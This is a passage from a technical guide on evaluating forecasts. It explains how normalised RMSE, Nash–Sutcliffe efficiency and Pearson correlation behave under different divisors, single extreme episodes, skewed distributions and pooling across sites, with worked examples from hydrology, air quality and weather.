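Dividing by **the mean** gives the figure that is easiest to explain, since 10% means that the RMSE is a tenth of the average observation. Like normalised mean bias, it requires a true zero and a mean well above zero. *Learning to Forecast Crop Growth* points out that a season with sparser leaves gets a higher normalised RMSE for the same RMSE. The paper says this makes seasons comparable, which is right if an error matters in proportion to the amount of leaf present.

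**The full range** depends on only two observations and tends to widen as the record gets longer. For normally distributed data, always forecasting the mean scores about 0.32 with ten observations and 0.15 with a thousand, although the forecast is no better. The range is at least twice the standard deviation, so a constant forecast of the observed mean cannot score worse than 0.5. *Exploratory Analysis of Deep Learning Models* builds part of a composite quality score from 1 minus this NRMSE. Forecast C would get 0.70 out of 1 on that part.

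Energy forecasters often divide RMSE by **installed capacity**, the maximum output of a power plant. Solar Forecast Arbiter does this automatically for solar power, and returns no normalised score for sunlight or weather variables, which have no capacity. Capacity does not depend on the weather during the evaluation, so the divisor stays fixed from year to year. Capacity is also much larger than typical output. If a 100-megawatt plant produces 15 megawatts on average, an RMSE of 6 megawatts is 6% of capacity but 40% of average output.

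Dividing by **the standard deviation** gives a constant forecast of the observed mean a score of 1, so climpred's documentation labels higher values as worse than climatology. When the same software scores individual ensemble members instead of their average, it multiplies the standard deviation by √2, because the root-mean-square difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is √2 standard deviations. A value of 1 then means that a member is no closer to the observation than a random draw from climatology. The constant forecast would score 0.71 on that scale.

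### The effect of a single episode

Dividing by the IQR gives forecast D a score of 1.82, although the forecast is exact on seven of the eight days. The single error of 36 accounts for all of D's RMSE, while the IQR does not reflect how high the episode was.

If the last day had been an ordinary 18 instead of 50 and D had still forecast 14, the RMSE would have been 1.41 instead of 12.73. The IQR would still have been 7, so D would have scored 0.20. The standard deviation would have fallen to 4.58, and dividing by it instead would have given a score of 0.31. The episode therefore raises the score ninefold when the RMSE is divided by the IQR, and threefold when it is divided by the standard deviation.

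If the episode were even higher, the RMSE divided by the IQR would increase without limit. The RMSE divided by the standard deviation could not exceed 1.07 for forecast D, because the missed episode also increases the standard deviation.

HydroErr's *nrmse_iqr*, a documentation page for hydrological software, describes the IQR version as the least sensitive to outliers of the package's three normalised RMSEs. This is true of the divisor but misleading about the score, because the numerator still squares the error on an extreme day and the IQR does not offset it. A score that extremes barely affect also needs a different numerator, such as the median absolute error.

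A divisor that barely changes with an episode is still useful. Forecast A makes the same errors with or without an episode, but its RMSE divided by the standard deviation is 0.22 in the series with the episode and 0.65 in the series without it. An official comparing two such years would conclude that the forecasts were three times better in the year with the smog episode. When the RMSE is divided by the IQR, the score is 0.43 in both series.

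### How the shape of the distribution changes the scale

When the RMSE is divided by the IQR, a forecast that always equals the observed mean has a score equal to the standard deviation of the observations divided by their IQR. This ratio depends only on the shape of their distribution.

For a normal distribution, the quartiles lie 0.674 standard deviations on either side of the mean, so the IQR is 1.349 standard deviations and the constant forecast scores 1/1.349, or 0.74.

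Concentrations and flows are often closer to a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values are normally distributed. If the logarithms have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the quartiles are $e^{-0.674} = 0.51$ and $e^{0.674} = 1.96$, so the IQR is 1.45. The standard deviation of the values themselves is $\sqrt{e(e-1)} = 2.16$. The constant forecast scores 2.16/1.45, or 1.49. (A different mean of the logarithms multiplies both figures by the same factor and leaves the ratio unchanged.)

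At the other extreme, a quantity that follows a smooth annual wave, as temperature roughly does in many places, spends much of the year near its highest and lowest values, which makes the IQR wide. The table gives the constant forecast's score in each case.

| Distribution of the observations | Standard deviation | IQR | 5th-to-95th percentile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
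| Normal | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Lognormal, log standard deviation 1 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 0.43 |

An IQR-normalised score of 0.7 can thus come from forecasts of very different quality. At that score, the forecast's RMSE is 40% larger than the constant forecast's for the sine wave, slightly smaller for normal data, and less than half as large for the lognormal data.

Dividing by the 5th-to-95th percentile range reduces this dependence on shape but does not remove it. The constant forecast's score then varies by a factor of 1.4, compared with 3 when dividing by the IQR. Authors who prefer the IQR can solve the problem by also reporting the standard deviation of the observations, so that readers can calculate the constant forecast's score.

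### Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency

Hydrologists usually report the version with the standard deviation in another form. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) compares the squared errors of the forecast with the squared departures of the observations from their mean:

$$\mathrm{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - O_i)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(O_i - \bar{O})^2}.$$

Dividing both sums by $n$ turns the numerator into the squared RMSE and the denominator into the squared standard deviation, so

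$$\mathrm{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{RMSE}^2}{s_O^2} = 1 - \left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}}{s_O}\right)^2.$$

The two scores contain the same information. For the Ega simulation, 1 − 0.355² is 0.874, which is the NSE that Zambrano-Bigiarini reports. The manual of hydroGOF (2026), the package used in that example, also lists the ratio RMSE/$s_O$ under the name RSR.

The identity is exact only if the standard deviation is calculated with a divisor of $n$. With $n-1$, a constant forecast of the mean for the eight invented days would have a normalised RMSE of 0.94 instead of 1, although its NSE would still be 0. The difference becomes negligible in long records.

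The five forecasts have NSEs of 0.95 (A), 0.75 (B), 0 (C), 0.14 (D) and 0.93 (E). NSE is a skill score in the strict sense, with the mean squared error as the underlying score and the observed mean as the reference forecast. Squaring makes the figures look better. For example, forecast B has half the RMSE of the constant forecast, which gives a normalised RMSE of 0.50 but an NSE of 0.75.

Like RMSE, NSE gives extra weight to large errors, which in rivers tend to occur at high flows. Zambrano-Bigiarini also calculated NSE from the logarithms of the Ega flows, so that adding 10 to a flow matters much more when the river is low. The NSE of the same simulation dropped from 0.87 to 0.48.

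Solar Forecast Arbiter and hydroGOF call the same formula $R^2$, the coefficient of determination. Readers may confuse it with the square of the Pearson correlation, which is 0.94 for the Ega simulation. *Exploratory Analysis of Deep Learning Models* also uses the formula under that name, but restricts the result to values between 0 and 1. Any forecast worse than the observed mean then scores 0, the same as forecast C, so the reader cannot see how bad it was.

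### Choosing and estimating the quantiles

With few data, the score depends considerably on the rule used to calculate the quantiles. Helsel and Hirsch's rule raises the IQR at the invented site from 7 to 9, which lowers forecast A's score from 0.43 to 0.33. The same rule would lower the score in a six-pair example from HydroErr's documentation from 0.26 to 0.16.

Longer records make the rule unimportant but do not remove sampling error. With 365 independent values from a normal distribution, the standard error is about 6% of the estimated value for the IQR and about 4% for the standard deviation, so the IQR is a slightly worse divisor. For the lognormal distribution above, the IQR is the better divisor. Its standard error is about 9%, while the standard deviation's is two to three times as large because a few extreme days largely determine the estimate. Persistence increases all these standard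 errors, since a year of similar consecutive days contains less information than 365 independent ones.

A wider pair of quantiles uses more of the distribution but is less resistant to extreme values. In a year of daily data, about 18 days lie above the 95th percentile, so a single week of smog affects the 5th-to-95th percentile range only slightly. In a short series, one extreme value can change the range substantially. With eight observations, the 95th percentile falls between the two highest, at 38.1, and replacing the highest value, 50, with 18 would shrink the range from 33.4 to 12.6.

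The score also depends on the period from which the quantiles are taken. Suppose that daily temperature at a site has an annual wave of 10 °C either side of its mean, plus day-to-day variation with a standard deviation of 3 °C. A forecast with an RMSE of 2 °C scores about 0.15 if the quantiles come from the whole year, because the seasonal cycle widens the IQR. The same forecast scores about 0.5 within a single month, when the season hardly changes. A published score should therefore be reported with the two quantiles, the rule for estimating them if the series is short, and the observations they came from.

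### Denominators that are too small or too large

If rain falls on fewer than a quarter of days, both the 25th and the 75th percentiles are zero, so the IQR is zero and the score is infinite or undefined. The same problem occurs with rivers that are dry for most of the year, and with pollutants that are usually below an instrument's detection limit and therefore recorded as a fixed value.

An IQR just above zero is more dangerous than an IQR of zero because the software returns an ordinary-looking number. If a site has rain on 27% of days, the 75th percentile of its daily rainfall might be 0.4 millimetres. The 25th percentile would be zero, giving an IQR of 0.4 millimetres. An RMSE of 4 millimetres would then score 10, and that score would reflect the frequency of drizzle more than the quality of the forecasts.

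Removing the dry days can also remove serious forecast errors. HydroErr has an option that drops every pair in which either the observed or the simulated value is zero. For rainfall, this deletes the days when rain was forecast but none fell, and the days when rain fell but none was forecast. A wider quantile range is safer, and works as long as it rains on well over 5% of days. The standard deviation is also safer, since it is zero only if every observation is the same. The RMSE can also always be reported in millimetres.

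A divisor that is too large is easier to miss than one that is too small. Geopotential height is roughly the altitude at which air pressure falls to a given value, and for 500 hectopascals (hPa) it is around 5,500 metres. Suppose its standard deviation at one place is 150 metres. A forecast with an RMSE of 30 metres then scores 20% when divided by the standard deviation but 0.5% when divided by the mean. Even a constant forecast of the mean scores only 2.7% when divided by the mean, which looks excellent although the forecast contains no information about the weather on any particular day.

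*Toward Trustworthy Short-Range Forecasts with AFNO* (Sunil, Deepthi and Rashid, 2026) tests a neural network that forecasts the atmosphere over western North America and the eastern Pacific, and reports a normalised RMSE between 0.0024 and 0.0047 for geopotential height. The study's formula divides by the full observed range for every variable, although values this small might suggest division by the mean.

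The published numbers do not fit that formula either. At 250 hPa, the NSE for geopotential height is 0.999994. By the identity above, the RMSE divided by the standard deviation should be √0.000006, or about 0.0024, which is the normalised RMSE that Sunil and colleagues report. Dividing by the range would have given at most about 0.0012, because the range is at least twice the standard deviation. This limit holds even though both figures are averages over a map. For geopotential height, temperature and wind, the reported values match those implied by the NSE to within 12% at all six pressure levels, so the divisor for these variables was probably the standard deviation. Humidity at high altitude fits neither divisor. At 250 hPa, its normalised RMSE is 0.0273, about four times the value implied by the NSE.

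Tan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *One2N*, had the opposite difficulty, a variable that hardly varies. Their system adds detail and corrections to the forecasts of an existing global weather model, NeuralGCM. They divide the RMSE by the standard deviation across the globe at a single moment, so a forecast that gives the correct global mean everywhere scores 1. For stratospheric geopotential between 1 and 30 hPa, NeuralGCM scored 2.60 on average and the corrected forecasts scored 0.27.

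Humidity in the upper stratosphere is so uniform that its standard deviation is tiny, so small errors can produce large normalised scores. Tan and colleagues still use the normalised score there, but read it together with the errors in physical units and the spatial correlation. They treat normalised errors as undefined when the denominator is zero. The error in physical units is a safer check than the correlation, which also has the standard deviation of the observations in its denominator.

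## Comparing and averaging scores across sites

Readers of site-by-site scores from a monitoring network usually want to know where the forecasts were best and how good they were overall. Both answers can change when the analyst divides the errors by the observed spread.

Suppose a forecasting system has an RMSE of 3 micrograms at a rural site, where the IQR of the observations is 4, and an RMSE of 9 at a roadside site, where the IQR is 20. The rural forecasts have a third of the raw error, but dividing by the IQR gives 0.75 at the rural site and 0.45 at the roadside site, so the rural forecasts are worse relative to the spread of the observations. If the rural observations follow a normal distribution, forecasting their mean every day would score 0.74, so the system may be no more useful there than a constant forecast.

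Without normalisation, sites with large variations dominate a network average. If both sites have equally long records, their combined mean squared error is (9 + 81)/2 = 45, which gives an RMSE of 6.7, and 90% of the squared error comes from the roadside site. Halving every rural error would lower the network RMSE by only 4%, while halving every roadside error would lower it by 43%. The average of the two normalised scores is 0.60, and it would fall by 31% if the rural errors were halved and by 19% if the roadside errors were halved.

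In *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors*, Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019) trained a single neural network to simulate 531 American rivers. Squared errors are generally smaller in dry basins with little flow than in large wet ones, so a network trained on plain squared error would fit the wet basins at the expense of the dry ones. To counter this, they divided each basin's squared errors by a measure of the spread in its observed flow.

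### Quiet sites and seasonal sites

Dividing RMSE by the standard deviation of the observations gives more weight to sites where the observations vary little, and measurement noise may account for most of the variation at those sites. If the true concentration at a site has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the instrument adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 2, the observations have a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5, and noise makes up 64% of their variance. A forecast that gave the true concentration every day would have an RMSE of 2 and a normalised RMSE of 0.80. If the true concentration had a standard deviation of 10, a perfect forecast would score 0.20 with the same instrument.

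A developer who saw those two scores might spend months trying to improve forecasts at the first site, where no improvement is possible. Some air-quality modellers instead divide the error by measurement uncertainty, as in the quality indicator of FAIRMODE, a European modelling network.

At a site where the river's flow hardly varies, a low NSE does not necessarily mean that the model has failed. Klotz, Gauch and colleagues (2024) point out in *The divide and measure nonconformity* that the mean flow at such a site is already a good estimate of each day's flow.

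Predictable variation has the opposite effect. Ruzzante, Knoben and colleagues (2025) note that models generally get high NSEs on strongly seasonal rivers, because the score does not separate seasonal variance from other kinds. A wide annual cycle increases the observed spread, as in the temperature example above, so a seasonal site can score better than a non-seasonal one even when the forecasts predict departures from the seasonal cycle equally well.

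### When to keep the raw units

Hydrologists disagree about whether to normalise at all. Williams argued in 2025 that NSE mixes a model's accuracy with the variability of the river, and that hydrologists should report RMSE or mean absolute error instead. Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Williams (2025)*, share this concern but don't think raw errors solve it, because they also mix accuracy with variability. They add that widely used scores give the field a standard test for comparing models.

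Clark and colleagues are right that raw errors do not solve the problem. RMSE is the normalised score multiplied by the spread, so a map of RMSE tends to show where rivers vary most. But the normalised score is not a pure measure of accuracy either, and for some purposes the raw error is what matters.

Raw units are the right choice when harm depends on the absolute concentration. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1208* (2026) sets out when governments must use modelled concentrations to judge whether air pollution exceeds legal limits. Those limits are concentrations, and they are no looser at sites where pollution varies a lot. Whatever the site's IQR, a typical error of 9 micrograms is more likely than one of 3 to put it on the wrong side of a limit.

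The same applies to health studies that assume each extra microgram does equal harm. An error of 3 micrograms then misstates the harm per person by the same amount everywhere, so a sensible network average would weight sites by population. A water company that needs the combined inflow from several rivers also cares about errors in cubic metres, and has good reason to let the largest river dominate the average.

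### Which forecast does a normalised average reward?

Normalisation changes how much each site counts, and it can also change which forecast has the best expected score. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*, worked this out for 1 − NSE, a loss (lower is better) equal to the mean squared error divided by the variance of the observations.

The forecaster has to issue the whole series before anyone knows how much the observations will vary. Let $w$ be 1 divided by the sum of squared departures of the observations from their mean. It depends on the observations but not on the forecast, so the expected loss is the sum over days of $E[w(F_i - O_i)^2]$, where $E$ is the average over all possible outcomes. Setting the derivative with respect to $F_i$ to zero gives $E[w(F_i - O_i)] = 0$, and therefore

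$$F_i^{*} = \frac{E[w\,O_i]}{E[w]}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}(O_j-\bar{O})^2}.$$

This is an inverse-spread-weighted mean. Plain squared error rewards the ordinary mean, $E[O_i]$, but the normalised version gives extra weight to outcomes in which the series turns out to vary little. (In statistical terms, the loss is consistent for the weighted mean.)

In the eight-day series, suppose the forecaster knows the first seven values, and the last day will bring either 50 (an episode) or 18 with equal probability. The sum of squared departures is 1512 with the episode and 168 without it, so average NSE gives the outcome without an episode nine times the weight. The forecast with the best expected score is therefore (9 × 18 + 50)/10 = 21.2, well below the ordinary mean of 34. Its expected loss is 0.30, compared with 0.85 for a forecast of 34, although its expected mean squared error is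 higher (52 against 32). A forecaster judged by average NSE thus has an incentive to forecast below the mean when an episode is possible.

The two means agree exactly when $w$ is uncorrelated with the observation on every day. Tyralis and Papacharalampous show that if reflecting every value about one constant gives an equally probable series, both means equal that constant. Independent normal values with the same mean and variance meet this symmetry condition if the series has more than three values.

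The two means can also converge as the series gets longer. If the variance within a series approaches the same number in every possible outcome, $w$ multiplied by the series length becomes nearly constant, and the loss approaches a constant multiple of mean squared error. The means then converge under a further condition on the covariance between $w$ and the observations. Many stationary processes meet these conditions. A longer series does not bring the means together when the series may come from either of two regimes with different means and variances, because the lower-variance regime keeps its extra weight at any length.

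Tyralis and Papacharalampous tested this on simulated data, with 10,000 series of 100 values in each of five settings. They calculated the ordinary and weighted means across the series for each day and used each mean as a forecast for every series. The table gives the average loss. A constant forecast of each series' own mean, which requires hindsight, always has a loss of 1.

| Simulated data | Ordinary mean | Weighted mean |
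|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent days, same mean every day | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Lognormal, independent days, same mean every day | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Normal, independent days, means differ by day | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Normal, dependent days, means differ by day | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Lognormal, dependent days, means differ by day | 1.23 | 0.96 |

With normal data, the choice makes no visible difference. In the last setting, which most resembles concentrations and flows, the ordinary mean has an average NSE of −0.23. An analyst would judge it worse than useless from that score, but its squared error is 0.6% lower than the weighted mean's.

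They then took daily flows from ten French rivers between 1999 and 2018 and calculated the same two means across the rivers for each of the 7,303 days. The least variable river had a weight of 0.54, and the other nine each had less than 0.10. The weighted mean was lower than the ordinary mean on 98% of days. It averaged 0.81 millimetres per day (flow as a depth of water over the river's basin), compared with 1.28 for the ordinary mean. The root-mean-square difference between the two series was 0.70 millimetres per day, or 54.8% of the mean flow.

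The French comparison exaggerates the practical problem because it uses one series of values for all ten rivers. A forecaster who can issue a separate forecast for each river has no reason to let a river that varies little influence the forecasts for the others. Only the uncertainty about how much each river will vary then matters, as in the eight-day example.

Tyralis and Papacharalampous also ran a more realistic test with a one-day-ahead model that uses the previous two days' flows and the time of year, with the same five parameters for all ten rivers. They fitted it once with squared error and once with the normalised loss, then compared the two versions on ten later years. Each version did better on the loss used to fit it, by 0.09% for squared error and 7.9% for the normalised loss. They recommend telling forecasters in advance which loss will be used.

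### Quantile ranges and square roots

The theorem is about squared error divided by variance, whereas quantile-normalised RMSE has a different divisor and a square root.

The argument still holds if only the divisor changes, because the derivation just needs a weight that depends on the observations and not on the forecast, as 1/IQR² does. Averaging squared error divided by the squared IQR therefore rewards forecasting the mean weighted by 1/IQR². But the size of the distortion can be very different. In the eight-day example, the IQR is 7 with or without the episode, so both outcomes get the same weight and the best forecast for the last day is the ordinary mean, 34. Dividing by the IQR still gives more weight to outcomes in which ordinary days vary less, but it does not penalise a forecaster for taking a rare episode into account.

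The square root causes more trouble because an average of RMSE divided by spread is no longer a sum of separate terms for each day. The same calculus gives each outcome a weight of 1/(spread × RMSE), which depends on the forecast itself. Outcomes in which the forecast did badly count for less, and this pulls the best forecast away from the mean and towards the more typical outcomes.

With only one uncertain day, the RMSE is proportional to the absolute error on that day. If the divisor is the standard deviation, the best forecast is 18, which ignores the episode. If the divisor is the IQR, every forecast from 18 to 50 has the same expected score. The effect is weaker in real series because they have errors on many days, so the RMSE varies less between outcomes. It is strongest where one or two extreme days dominate the error. Averaging the squared scores and then taking the square root avoids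 this part of the problem.

### Pooling, means, medians and maps

An analyst can combine sites by pooling all the pairs and calculating one score, or by calculating a score for each site and summarising the results. The two methods can give very different answers.

Suppose one site has an observed mean of 5 and a forecast mean of 10, and another has an observed mean of 50 and a forecast mean of 45. With equally long records, the pooled NMB is (55 − 55)/55 = 0%. The site values are +100% and −10%, which average +45%. Pooled NMB is also an average of the site values, but it weights each site by its share of the observed total, here 9% and 91%.

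The pooled figure is right for the total across both sites, but the average of +45% describes neither site. Averaging the absolute values gives 55%, and at least prevents biases of +50% and −50% from cancelling to zero. When two sites differ this much, the clearest summary gives each site's value separately.

RMSE is straightforward to pool because the pooled value always lies between the lowest and highest site values. However, CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, warns on its verification web page that pooling can mask variations. In the opening example, the pooled RMSE of 6.7 is far from the error at either site.

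Dividing by a pooled spread is more misleading. Two sites with observed means of 10 and 50 and a standard deviation of 3 at each have a pooled standard deviation of √(3² + 20²) = 20.2, because the pooled figure includes the difference between the sites. Forecasting each site's own mean every day has an RMSE of 3. Its normalised RMSE is therefore 0.15 and its NSE is 0.98, although the NSE at each site is 0. (Pooling can produce a high Pearson correlation in the same way.)

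Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, demonstrated the effect for scores of yes-or-no forecasts. They invented two islands where weather forecasting is impossible and drew both forecasts and observations at random from each island's own climatology. The pooled scores still showed skill, and the apparent skill increased as the islands' climates became more different.

In a further experiment, the forecasts were worthless on one island and good on the other. When Hamill and Juras tripled the standard deviation on the island with good forecasts, the pooled score rose from 0.19 to 0.50 because that island now dominated it. That island's own score rose only from 0.42 to 0.53, and the other island's score stayed near zero.

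Hamill and Juras also found a large effect in real forecasts of more than 5 millimetres of rain in a day, covering 25 winters across the United States. They used the equitable threat score, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for random ones. The score was 0.415 when they pooled every location, but about 0.28 when they grouped locations by how often such rain falls, scored each group and averaged the results. They recommend checking that a climatological forecast scores zero before using any pooled skill score.

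Pooled NSE can be higher than the NSE of every part. Klotz and colleagues give an example in which one stretch of a river record has an NSE of 0.77, a later stretch containing a large flood has 0.75, and the whole record has 0.80. The mean of the whole record is a poorer reference forecast for each stretch than that stretch's own mean, so the model scores better against it. They prove that the overall NSE is never lower than that of the worst part, but its only upper bound is 1. The same applies when records from separate rivers are pooled.

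Averaging site scores avoids this inflation but is sensitive to extreme values, because NSE has no lower limit. If 99 sites have an NSE of 0.70 and one desert river has −20, the mean is 0.49. The median is still 0.70, and would stay there however low 49 of the 100 sites scored. *Accurate Hydrologic Modeling Using Less Information* (2019) therefore gives the mean, the median and the number of sites with a negative NSE.

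The mean and median can respond differently to the same change. When Kratzert and colleagues trained their network on the normalised loss instead of plain squared error, the mean NSE rose from 0.63 to 0.67 but the median barely moved, so reporting only the median would have hidden most of the improvement.

Which system has the better mean score can also depend on whether the analyst averages normalised RMSE or NSE. Suppose system X has normalised RMSEs of 0.2 and 1.0 at two sites, and system Y has 0.65 at both. X has the better mean normalised RMSE (0.60 against 0.65), but Y has the better mean NSE (0.58 against 0.48), because NSE uses the squared error, which gives X's bad site more weight. With an odd number of sites, the median ranks systems the same way on both scales.

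A map of scores can show patterns that an average hides, such as poor scores that all lie in one mountain range. But the pattern in a map of normalised scores partly reflects climate. Gründemann, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large-domain model performance under sampling uncertainty*, examined a national river model at about 4,900 American sites. The areas where simple methods beat the model only partly overlapped with the areas where its scores were low, so someone who looked only at low scores would miss some places where the model could be improved.

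Differences between neighbouring dots on a map may also be due to chance. *The abuse of popular performance metrics in hydrologic modeling* found substantial sampling uncertainty in the NSE at individual sites, because a few very large squared errors can determine much of the score. Using different years could change the colour of many dots.

### Fixed denominators and added constants

Most analysts calculate the spread from the same period as the errors, so the score at a site can change from year to year even when the forecasts are equally good. Klotz and colleagues show an extreme case, a river in a dry region where the NSE was above 0.7 for the whole period but negative in four of the years, and below −0.5 in two of those four. In some of those years the flow varied so little that the annual mean was very hard to beat.

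The annual scores varied less when NSE took its denominator from the earlier period used to train the model, and the score for all the years together lay within the range of the annual scores. Because this denominator is fixed, the score changes from one year to the next only if the squared errors change.

Fixing the denominator also removes the incentive to underforecast episodes when the score uses squared errors. The weight no longer depends on the outcome, so the best forecast for the last of the eight days is again 34. But quiet sites still count for more in the network average, which affects any model that shares parameters between sites.

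The disadvantage of a historical denominator is that conditions may have changed since. If a city has halved its traffic emissions, the spread from ten years ago may be twice the current one, and every normalised RMSE would then be half as large as with a current denominator. A constant forecast of the test-period mean also no longer scores exactly 1. For tracking one system over several years, a fixed denominator is usually better if the historical period is long and conditions have not changed much.

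Neither choice of period helps at a site where the spread is always close to zero. Kratzert and colleagues dealt with this by adding a constant to the denominator, so that each squared error at basin $b$ becomes

$$\frac{(F_i-O_i)^2}{(s_b+\varepsilon)^2}, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1,$$

where $s_b$ is the standard deviation of the flow in the training period. Without the constant, a basin with a standard deviation of 0.05 would have 1,600 times the weight of one with a standard deviation of 2. With it, the ratio is 196.

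The text describes the constant as added to the variance, but the formula adds it to the standard deviation. Adding it to the variance would reduce the ratio to 40, so anyone reproducing the score needs to know which version was used. The constant also has units, so adding 0.1 to a spread in millimetres per day is a different adjustment from adding 0.1 to a spread in cubic metres per second. Tyralis and Papacharalampous show that when the denominator comes from the observations being scored, adding a constant changes the weights and therefore the forecast that the score rewards.

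Alternatively, an analyst could divide by the observed spread or a stated minimum, whichever is greater, which would leave the scores at most sites unchanged. A natural minimum is the spread that instrument noise alone would produce, since dividing by anything smaller would magnify errors that no forecast could avoid. The European Commission uses a similar rule to decide which places have pollution levels close to those at a monitoring station. It permits a difference of 15% of the station's concentration or a fixed minimum, whichever is greater.

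## Pearson correlation

The Pearson correlation, $r$, is the covariance of forecasts and observations divided by the product of their standard deviations:

$$r = \frac{\sum x_i\,y_i}{\sqrt{\sum x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum y_i^2}},$$

where $x_i = F_i-\bar{F}$ is the forecast's departure from the mean forecast on day $i$, and $y_i = O_i-\bar{O}$ is the observation's departure from the mean observation.

A day adds to the numerator when the forecast and the observation are on the same side of their means, and subtracts from it when they are on opposite sides. The correlation lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when the points on a graph of observations against forecasts lie exactly on a rising straight line, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one.

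Adding a constant to every forecast, or multiplying every forecast by a positive number, leaves $r$ unchanged. If each $F_i$ becomes $a + bF_i$, where $b > 0$, the mean becomes $a + b\bar{F}$ and each departure from the mean becomes $b(F_i - \bar{F})$. The constant $a$ drops out, and $b$ cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. A negative $b$ reverses the sign of $r$. Correlation therefore works for temperatures in Celsius, where normalised mean bias fails. For the same reason, linear bias has no effect on the score, as EUMeTrain's training page *Correlation coefficient* stresses.

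The table gives the sums for the invented series. The squared departures of the observations add up to 1512 in every row.

| Forecast | Sum of products | Squared departures of the forecasts | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (3 too high every day) | 1512 | 1512 | 1 |
| B (half of each departure from the mean) | 756 | 378 | 1 |
| C (15 every day) | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| D (exact, but misses the episode) | 252 | 126 | 0.58 |
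| E (10 on ordinary days, exact on the episode) | 1400 | 1400 | 0.96 |

Forecasts A and B both have a perfect score of $r = 1$ despite their errors. Forecast C never varies, so its $r$ is undefined (the formula gives 0/0). Unlike normalised mean bias, $r$ depends on timing. For example, swapping the first and last values of forecast E lowers its $r$ from 0.96 to −0.30.

### A high correlation from one day

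Forecast E contains no information about differences between the seven ordinary days, yet it has an $r$ of 0.96. The episode contributes 1225 of the 1400 in the numerator of $r$.

A forecast can have a high $r$ even if it gets the ordinary days backwards. Suppose it gives 16, 14, 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4 for the first seven days, the reverse of what happened, and then 50 for the episode. Its $r$ is −1 over the first seven days but 0.85 over all eight. Conversely, one missed day lowers forecast D's $r$ from 1 to 0.58.

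A scatter plot shows both cases. Recalculating $r$ without the highest day also helps, although removing part of the observed range tends to change $r$ even when the forecasts are equally good throughout.

### Sites with different means

Pooling sites can create a correlation that exists at none of them. Suppose two sites have mean concentrations of 10 and 40, and the forecasts have the right mean at each. At both sites, the forecasts and observations each have a standard deviation of 5 and are uncorrelated from day to day.

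With equally long records, the pooled covariance is the average covariance within the sites plus the covariance of the site means. Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, proves this decomposition, the law of total covariance, for data grouped into geographical zones. Here the first part is 0. Both site means are 15 away from the overall mean of 25, so the second part is 15² = 225. The pooled variance of each series is 25 + 225 = 250, and

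$$r = \frac{0 + 225}{250} = 0.90.$$

All of this correlation comes from knowing which site is more polluted.

The two-island experiment by Hamill and Juras has the same structure. Its forecasts were random, and the islands had mean temperatures of $+\alpha$ and $-\alpha$, each with a standard deviation of 1. Hamill and Juras did not calculate $r$, but for their single-valued forecasts it would be $\alpha^2/(\alpha^2 + 1)$. This gives 0.5 for $\alpha = 1$ and 0.9 for $\alpha = 3$, which is the example above in different units.

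They also point out that the inflation makes it harder to tell good forecasts from mediocre ones. In the example with means of 10 and 40, making the forecasts perfect would raise the correlation at each site from 0 to 1 but the pooled $r$ only from 0.90 to 1. Hamill and Juras extend the warning to data that mix seasons or times of day.

Pooling can also hide a real correlation. Suppose two sites both have an observed mean of 20, and the forecasts track every fluctuation exactly but are 10 too high at one site and 10 too low at the other. With a standard deviation of 5 within each site, $r$ is 1 at both sites and 0.45 when the data are pooled. The pooled value is lower because the offset differs between sites, whereas adding the same constant to every forecast would leave $r$ unchanged.

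The sign can change too, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) illustrates it with the length and width of iris sepals, which are negatively correlated when three species are pooled because the species means are negatively correlated. Subtracting each group's mean from both variables before calculating the correlation avoids this problem.

That removes the effect of the means, but groups with larger variances still count for more. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) gives an example with two equally weighted groups whose correlations are 0 and 1. When all the variances are 1, the pooled correlation is 0.5. Doubling both variables in the second group raises it to 4/5, although neither group's correlation has changed. Also dividing each group's departures from its mean by their standard deviations would return the pooled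 correlation to 0.5, the average of the two groups' correlations.

### Shared seasonal cycles

A seasonal cycle inflates $r$ at a single site in the same way, with months in place of sites. Suppose temperature follows an annual wave of 10 °C either side of its mean, which has a variance of 10²/2 = 50. The observations also have day-to-day variation with a variance of 12.5, a standard deviation of about 3.5 °C. The forecasts reproduce the annual wave exactly and add noise of the same variance that is unrelated to the weather. Only the wave contributes to the covariance, so

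$$r = \frac{50}{50 + 12.5} = 0.8.$$

If the forecast and observed day-to-day variations had a correlation of $\rho$, the overall correlation would be $0.8 + 0.2\rho$. It would therefore rise only from 0.8 to 1 as the daily forecasts went from worthless to perfect.

For this reason, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2015) warns in a user guide that direct correlations can be misleadingly high, and describes subtracting the climatology from both series as established practice.

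### Correlation over time and across space

A correlation of 0.8 can mean quite different things depending on which pairs of forecasts and observations it is calculated from. A temporal correlation uses a series of days at one site and measures whether the forecasts rise and fall at the right times. A spatial correlation uses many places, either at one moment or averaged over a period, and measures whether the high and low values are in the right places.

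The AeroCom evaluation website reports temporal and spatial correlation separately. "R-Time" is the median of the correlations calculated at each station. "R-Space" is the correlation across stations after each station's series has been averaged over time. The website also lists a plain "R".

For the two sites with means of 10 and 40, the temporal correlation is 0 at both, the pooled correlation is 0.90 and the correlation of the averages is 1. Two points always lie on a straight line, but a hundred sites with correctly forecast means would also give 1. An epidemiologist could use these forecasts to compare long-term exposure between cities, but they would not help anyone decide whether to go running tomorrow.

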